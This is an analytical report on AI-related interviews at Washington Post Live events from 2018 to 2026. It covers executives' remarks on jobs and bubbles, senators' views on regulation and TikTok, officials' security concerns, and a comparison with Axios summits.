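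Bret Taylor spoke in a separate programme on 25 June. He chaired OpenAI's board and ran Sierra, a start-up selling AI agents for customer service. In The Washington Post's *Bret Taylor, Rebecca Mishuris and Lloyd Minor* (2024), he said the AI boom might be "a bit of a bubble" and that the technology would "almost certainly" displace certain jobs.

Taylor had told Robison (2024), in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*, that he would recuse himself at OpenAI whenever its business might overlap with Sierra's. That addresses conflicts in the boardroom. Sierra's product was more relevant to viewers of the interview, because its agents do work that call centres otherwise hire people to do, and Taylor's forecast about jobs partly described that product.

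Taylor has since repeated both views more strongly. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him on the "very uncomfortable" transition facing people whose sense of worth depends on work that AI can now do, including programmers like himself. A month later, he agreed with Altman that AI was in a bubble. *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman's belief* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him in its headline as saying, "A lot of people will lose a lot of money." He also expected big winners, so he was not warning against investing in AI. By late 2026 the boom had not collapsed, and his prediction remains unresolved.

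### Sankar, Manyika and Hoffman, 2024 and 2025

Palantir's Shyam Sankar spoke at the New York summit on 5 December 2024, where one of the subjects was America's technological standing. A search found neither a transcript of his session nor the interviewer's name. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned Sankar and three other technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. Critics saw a conflict of interest because Palantir sells software to the army.

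David Ignatius interviewed both James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Hoffman at the Global AI Summit on 23 September 2025. The Post released Manyika's interview together with Kristalina Georgieva's, under the subject of AI's effect on the world economy and workforce. The Post quoted neither of them in its summary.

Hoffman appeared with the cancer scientist Siddhartha Mukherjee to discuss their new company, Manas AI. Masters of Scale's *AI’s new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage* describes it as a drug discovery company. In June 2024, Ignatius's colleague had asked Hoffman about the future of AI in general. Fifteen months later, the interview was partly about his own start-up. This gave viewers a more concrete claim to check, but it also publicized the company. Developing a drug usually takes many years, so it is too early to judge Manas by its results.

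### Risk, regulation, jobs and China

None of these guests called for a halt to AI development in any answer on record. They disagreed more about who should control it. Suleyman wanted open-source developers held accountable as well as big companies. By contrast, The Washington Post (2024) reported that the investor Steve Case, who co-founded AOL, spoke about the need for open-source AI at a Post Live event on 14 May 2024. Case compared the moment to the rise of the internet, which grew up on open standards. Each man's position suited his business, since Inflection kept its models closed and an investor in young companies gains if they can build on free ones. An interviewer could usefully have asked about this, though it doesn't make either of them wrong.

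They also meant different things by government involvement. Suleyman meant independent testing, and he was the only one of the three to propose a check on what an AI company could release. Makanju, at least on chips, meant staying close to the US government. Gelsinger mainly wanted money and better incentives. He complained that American policy did not "encourage long-term capital investments" and that companies worked to a "90-day shot clock".

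The tone on jobs changed over time. In 2023 Suleyman told Passariello that AI would make people "radically more efficient" and "way more productive". He said nothing about unemployment, even when a viewer asked about studios using AI to replace writers and actors, and answered that artists have always copied one another. Nine months later Taylor was more candid, accepting that some people would lose their jobs. The Post's summary doesn't show which jobs he meant or what he thought anyone should do for those people.

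The answers were least consistent on China. Gelsinger justified the subsidies by citing competition with international rivals, and Lee was one of those competitors. Suleyman was talking about the companies when he denied there was an arms race, and Passariello never asked him about China. In The Wall Street Journal's *Reid Hoffman Says AI Isn’t an ‘Arms Race’*, an interview about his 2025 book *Superagency*, Hoffman rejected the idea of an arms race but also said that America needed to win. Those statements seem to conflict, unless he objected only to the military comparison.

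### The heads of the largest laboratories

A search found no Post Live interviews with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but it may have missed some, since the podcast feed alone had 1,594 episodes by mid-2024. Altman appeared alongside executives from Google and Meta in a video that introduced the March 2024 election panel, but he was not a guest.

All three gave similar interviews elsewhere. Altman took questions about elections and disinformation at a Brookings (2024) webinar on 7 May, seven weeks after Makanju discussed the same subject at the Post. Amodei spoke to the Council on Foreign Relations' president in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He and Hassabis also appeared together at Davos in a World Economic Forum session on what happens after AI surpasses people at nearly everything.

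Post Live came closest to interviewing Hassabis on 17 September 2025, when it spoke to Colin Murdoch, president of Isomorphic Labs, about cancer care. Hassabis is chief executive of both Isomorphic Labs and DeepMind (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). Suleyman and Lee ran smaller laboratories when they appeared. The Washington Post's published programme for 26 October 2023 listed Alexandr Wang as head of Scale AI, which prepared training data for other companies' models. He took charge of a major laboratory only in 2025, when Meta hired him to lead its work on superintelligence.

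## What lawmakers, officials and safety figures said, and whether policy changed

Lawmakers and officials mostly used Post Live to explain positions they already held. Some of their remarks made news, but there is no sign that any session changed AI policy.

### Lawmakers

Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young spoke at the 2018 event, when few in Congress were working on AI. According to IEEE-USA, they described how congressional leaders were working with business on possible regulatory issues. *Washington Post Transformers*, the sponsor's account, adds that they discussed diversifying the workforce and preparing people for future jobs. Neither account quotes them on regulation. Three months before the event, they had introduced a bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI.

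Much more survives from an interview on 12 September 2023 with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, who led the Senate's AI caucus. The next day was the first of the AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had organised with Heinrich, Rounds and Young because he thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that other senators could attend the forum but not speak or ask questions. The press and the public could not attend. Rounds said the executives might be "a little bit more candid" behind closed doors.

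The interview therefore let the public hear two of the organisers answer questions. Leigh Ann Caldwell of the Post asked about a plan by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to require AI companies to get licences from a single regulator and to deny them the legal shield that protects websites from lawsuits. Both guests said they would consider it but wanted the existing committees to decide. Heinrich was trying to work out "the threshold at which you begin to regulate something". He would leave low-risk uses alone, but wanted thorough testing of any system that drives a car or controls other machinery. Rounds preferred light regulation, according to NM Political Report, a news site in Heinrich's state.

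Heinrich also expected no AI law in 2023, a forecast that The Hill used as its headline, *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely*, but he thought Congress could pass a package the following year. He was right about 2023. White House Correspondents Insider (2024) reported that in May 2024 Schumer was still promising a "roadmap" that committees would turn into legislation. That Congress ended without passing a broad AI law.

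Young returned in March 2024 with Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. They discussed TikTok, competition in AI and the CHIPS and Science Act, which Warner had co-written and which provided Intel's subsidies. In February 2025 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had recently led the House's task force on AI, argued for bipartisan regulation, judging by the title of Washington Post Live's *Rep. Jay Obernolte on why bipartisan regulation is essential for the future* (2025). A search found no remarks on AI at Post Live in 2025 by Representatives Brett Guthrie or Michael McCaul.

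Post Live was still holding AI events in 2026, although its podcast had gone quiet. In late February, about three weeks after the Post began its layoffs, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, spoke at "Building America: Powering the AI Age". *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from his office, quotes him as saying "I don't worry about being replaced", because people would work with AI. He recalled that staff at his small business panicked when they saw an AI tool's comments on the monthly accounts, and said he had told them they would do more work with the same team. For workers who do need new jobs, he promoted his legislation that lets students use federal Pell grants for short courses.

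Budd thought electricity was the main constraint on AI. He said the United States needed to add about 85 gigawatts a year to keep up with demand, citing something Sam Altman had told him in conversation. Senators can hear from AI executives directly, without watching newspaper interviews.

At least one member of Congress seems to have appeared in a sponsored segment. Washington Post Live's page for 6 February 2024 lists Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, under "Content from TechNet". She was to talk with the head of TechNet, a technology trade group, about how AI is "changing lives, improving the economy, and keeping us safe". This segment fits the February subject, unlike the leftover Esri text on the same page, so TechNet was probably a sponsor that day. In 2009 the Post offered sponsors private dinners with members of Congress. A public conversation is much less objectionable,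 but it still let a lobby group share a stage with a lawmaker without a Post journalist asking the questions.

### Officials and a retired general

Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, made the strongest call for regulation on record from these events. She told David Ignatius in June 2024 that voluntary commitments by AI companies had "no real teeth" and that Congress needed to act, according to MeriTalk. She was criticizing, while in office, the kind of commitments the White House had negotiated the year before. She also said that companies with a duty to their shareholders could not go on operating with "complete impunity".

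Easterly mainly feared that terrorists, criminals and hostile states would misuse AI. She had run counterterrorism at the National Security Council, where she and her colleagues used to think of Al-Qaeda as "chief bomb maker". "Now think about Al-Qaeda as chief AI officer," she said.

Ignatius had just interviewed Mark Milley, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Milley expected the armed forces of the United States, Russia and China to "become robotic" within 10 to 15 years, with "a pilot-less Air Force, a sailor-less Navy, a crew-less tank", though some people would still serve in all of them. He thought whichever country made the best military use of AI would have a decisive advantage, and he wanted it to be the United States. Milley was arguing for moving quickly, and Easterly for setting limits. A government can adopt AI for its army and also regulate the companies that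 make it, but it would have been useful to hear the two discuss this together.

Stefanie Tompkins, the director of DARPA, spoke in March 2024 about her agency's history, AI's effect on society and the future of military technology, according to Washington Post Live's summary, which doesn't quote her. There are no quotations from Kristalina Georgieva's 2025 interview either, but the IMF, which she heads, had estimated in January 2024 that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide.

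### What "safety" meant

In the 2024 programmes, "safety" mostly meant protection from people who use AI to deceive, hack or kill. Researchers also use the word for the risk that an AI system might act against its developers' wishes and people might be unable to stop it. The February, March and June programmes had no session devoted to that risk.

Elections received the most attention. Maria Ressa said in June that "Americans are really not prepared" for the coming presidential election, according to Washington Post Live's *Nobel Laureate Maria Ressa on how AI could impact elections and democracy* (2024). The summary doesn't give her reasons.

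Post reporters had been more specific at a Washington Post Live panel in March. Pranshu Verma described a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire, and fake audio in Slovakia of a politician talking about raising the price of beer. He said that no government was known to be behind these fakes, and that a lone political operative or a bored teenager could make one. He also described a harmless use in India, where AI was translating Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speeches into languages he doesn't speak.

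Verma thought the bigger problem might be the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when the public knows recordings can be fake. Donald Trump had claimed that an advertisement by the Lincoln Project, a group that opposes him, was AI-generated, although it showed real mistakes that reporters had witnessed. In Taiwan, a lawmaker's allies made the same claim about a recording that appeared to show him entering a hotel with a woman who was not his wife. An Indian politician made it about audio concerning corruption. Only the Trump example clearly involves a real recording. Verma said nobody knew whether the Taiwanese recording was genuine, but doubt alone could help the politician.

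This is a better point than the usual warning about deepfakes, because the harm can occur even if fakes don't improve. Detection tools, which the Post demonstrated on stage that morning, help only if people believe the result. Sarah Ellison, another reporter on the panel, wanted people to look more closely at why people want to believe false stories and how traditional media spread claims that start online.

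The March summit ended with Jonathan Capehart interviewing Adam Bry, whose company, Skydio, had hundreds of drones in Ukraine. Prosecutors there were using them to make 3D models of more than 100 damaged civilian buildings as evidence of Russian war crimes. When Capehart asked about the ethics of armed drones, Bry said Skydio made drones for surveillance, not for strikes, but conceded that gathering information was "still part of the kill chain". Capehart also pressed him on police surveillance and on who controls the footage.

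Capehart then asked whether anything about the technology gave Bry pause, and mentioned the *Terminator* films. Bry joked that some of Skydio's software might be named after Skynet, the films' murderous computer network, and called himself a technology optimist. Capehart next asked how to become an expert drone pilot. This exchange was the closest any 2024 session with a surviving transcript came to discussing loss of control over AI.

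In 2023, after hundreds of experts signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Easterly said there was "a lot to worry about there" (ExecutiveGov, 2023). At Post Live a year later she said, "I don't want to be labeled as a doomer". Two remarks are too few to show that she changed her mind, but the second suggests that officials had begun to find the subject embarrassing.

The three 2024 programmes do not include the best-known people who warn about losing control of AI, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. They also do not include the heads of government AI safety institutes. Any of these people may have appeared at another event, since the programmes cover only a small part of Post Live's output. Meredith Whittaker, whose criticism of AI has mainly concerned the power of the companies that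 make it, appeared in 2018, but neither the attendee's nor the sponsor's account records what she said.

The Senate invited a wider range of people to discuss these risks. Bengio and Russell gave statements at the eighth AI Insight Forum in December 2023, as did Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, also lists sceptics such as Andrew Ng. Post Live's three programmes followed within about six months, so its producers could easily have known whom to ask.

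### TikTok

The TikTok law is the case where Post Live's influence might seem most likely. On 13 March 2024, the House voted 352 to 65 for a bill that would force ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or face a ban. Warner and Young discussed the bill on stage eight days later, when the Senate had no vote planned. President Biden signed a version of it on 24 April.

Warner argued that Chinese spies could obtain Americans' data through TikTok. Mozilla reported that he didn't mind whether a British or Brazilian company bought the app, as long as the buyer was not from a country that American law names as an adversary. Young said he had not written a bill on TikTok but had long worked to protect the United States from China, which had "weaponized our economic interdependence".

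Neither man said anything new. Warner had proposed a bill, the RESTRICT Act, in 2023. The German Marshall Fund's *Navigating Geopolitics in the Digital Age* explains that the bill would have let the Commerce Department identify risky transactions with adversary countries through platforms such as TikTok. Warner would have supported a forced sale even without Caldwell's interview.

The bill advanced because House leaders attached it to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which most senators wanted to pass. They also gave ByteDance up to a year to sell, instead of six months. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible, had asked for that extension and then supported the bill. She had also been a Post Live guest six years earlier, but chairing the committee gave her a much better way to affect the law.

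The 25-minute interview was a very small part of the debate over the bill. TikTok was also lobbying hard against it. The company messaged users telling them to contact Congress, and Cat Zakrzewski told the Post's election panel that some congressional offices had shut down their phone lines because of all the calls. She said politicians were weighing the security concerns against the risk of angering young voters.

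The European Union's AI Act shows even more clearly that timing alone is not evidence of influence. Dragoș Tudorache spoke to Post Live on 12 March 2024, and the European Parliament approved the Act the next day. The interview is not a plausible cause of the approval, because Tudorache had led the Parliament's work on the law and negotiators had settled its main terms in December. Post Live invited him because the vote was coming, and pending legislation probably explains the TikTok case too.

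### Other evidence of influence

A citation in a bill, a hearing or an official report would be stronger evidence of policy influence. None has come to light, but only a full search of those records could rule one out. The only official documents known to mention the sessions are press releases, which show that politicians valued the publicity. Senator Martin Heinrich's office advertised his interview in *Heinrich to Headline The Washington Post Live Forum on Artificial Intelligence*, and Budd's office published highlights of his afterwards.

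The Hill, MeriTalk and NM Political Report covered the Heinrich and Rounds interview, and MeriTalk also covered Milley and Easterly. So Post Live could spread a statement, at least among people who follow technology policy. Companies and campaigners could learn from The Hill's story that they had more time before Congress acted. This was useful, but it came from Heinrich's knowledge of the Senate, and he could have told any reporter the same thing.

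Some speakers acted on AI after their appearances. Later in 2024, Easterly appointed Lisa Einstein as CISA's first chief AI officer, though Einstein had led the agency's AI work since 2023, according to its announcement. On the day of Easterly's interview, CISA held an exercise in which government and industry practised responding to an AI security incident. CISA said the exercise would help it prepare a playbook on such incidents. The agency must have planned the exercise before the interview, so Easterly was describing concerns it was already working on.

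Post Live's choice of guests explains its sessions' connection to policy better than any influence the sessions had. It invited people who already had some power over AI policy, or access to those who did. Young, Heinrich and Rounds hosted the AI Insight Forums with Schumer. Amanda Ballantyne, who directs the AFL-CIO's technology institute, gave a statement at the second forum in October 2023 and spoke at Post Live the following March. She also sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, according to Post Live's programme.

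The investor Steve Case and Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, appeared at Post Live on 14 May 2024. They were two more of the 18 outside experts in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office. Givens discussed the EU's law with Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, and the need for "guardrails" on software that makes decisions about people. The Senate had invited all three experts before they appeared at Post Live.

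The interviews may still have had an effect. A congressional aide may have heard an argument from Ballantyne or Givens and used it later without saying where it came from. But any such effect would be hard to separate from that of their statements to the Senate, their meetings with lawmakers and their other public appearances. Milley, for example, spoke within weeks at an event run by the news company Axios, where he again gave a horizon of 10 to 15 years and added that up to a third of the American military could be robotic. Axios' *Gen. Mark Milley says we are amidst “the most fundamental change”* (2024) reports that McCaul and Anne Neuberger, a Post Live guest that February, spoke at the same event.

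### Compared with Axios

Axios also runs an annual AI summit in Washington, and by 2025 it was attracting guests with more direct power over AI than the Post's. The two companies held conferences six days apart that September:

| Event | Government and international guests | Company guests | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios AI+ DC, 17 September 2025 | Senators Ted Cruz and Mark Kelly; Representative Ro Khanna; White House adviser Sriram Krishnan | Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic; Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD | Center for Audit Quality, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intuit |
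| Global AI Summit, 23 September 2025 | Kristalina Georgieva of the IMF; a United Nations speaker | James Manyika of Google; Reid Hoffman | University of Maryland |
| Axios AI+DC, 25 March 2026 | Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner; Representative Kat Cammack; White House science adviser Michael Kratsios | Dina Powell McCormick of Meta; Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit | Accenture Federal Services, Adobe, Allison, Anthropic, Build American AI, Skydio, UnitedHealth Group |

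The guests in the first row come mainly from the speaker list that Axios (2025) published beforehand. The Post's summit was more international and included a discussion of the digital divide with speakers from the Vatican, the United Nations and Kenya. Axios was better placed to question the people making American AI policy. In 2025 it also hosted the head of a leading AI laboratory, which Post Live is not known to have done. Axios (2025) reported that Amodei called American chips perhaps the country's only advantage over China and warned about lost jobs.

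Axios also sells sponsored segments, called "View From the Top", and its sponsors had at least as much interest in policy as the Post's. Anthropic, whose founders had been guests in 2025, was a sponsor in 2026, and its head of public policy used her segment to say that over 70% of Americans want the government to play a role in AI's future. Another sponsor, Build American AI, campaigns for a single national AI law in place of state laws. Having sponsors on different sides of an argument gives some protection against favouring one side, and the Post had only the University of Maryland in 2025. Axios (2026) put the sponsors' remarks in a separate section of its summary, which makes them easier to recognise than the Post's June 2024 agenda did with labels in its speaker list.

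Warner told Axios that AI's economic disruption would be "exponentially bigger" than he had thought a few months earlier. He bet that unemployment among recent graduates, which he put at 9%, would reach 30% or 35% before 2028. His known remarks at Post Live include no similar admission that he had changed his mind.
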